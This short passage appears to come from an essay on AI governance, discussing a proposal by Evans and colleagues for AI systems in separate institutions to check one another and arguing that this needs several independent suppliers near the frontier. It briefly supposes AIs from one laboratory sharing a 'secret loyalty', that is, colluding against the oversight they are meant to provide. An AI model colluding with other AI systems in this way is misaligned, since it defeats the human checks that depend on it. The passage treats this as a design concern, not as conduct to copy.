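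Evans and colleagues object to policies designed to prevent a single dominant machine, because they think it may never exist. But their proposal would also be useful if such a machine were possible, provided that the institutions were in place before one project pulled far ahead. One AI can check another only if it is independent and capable enough to understand what the other is doing. A court's AI would not be independent if it came from the same laboratory as the ministry's and the two shared a secret loyalty. The proposed checks and balances therefore require several suppliers to stay close to the frontier.
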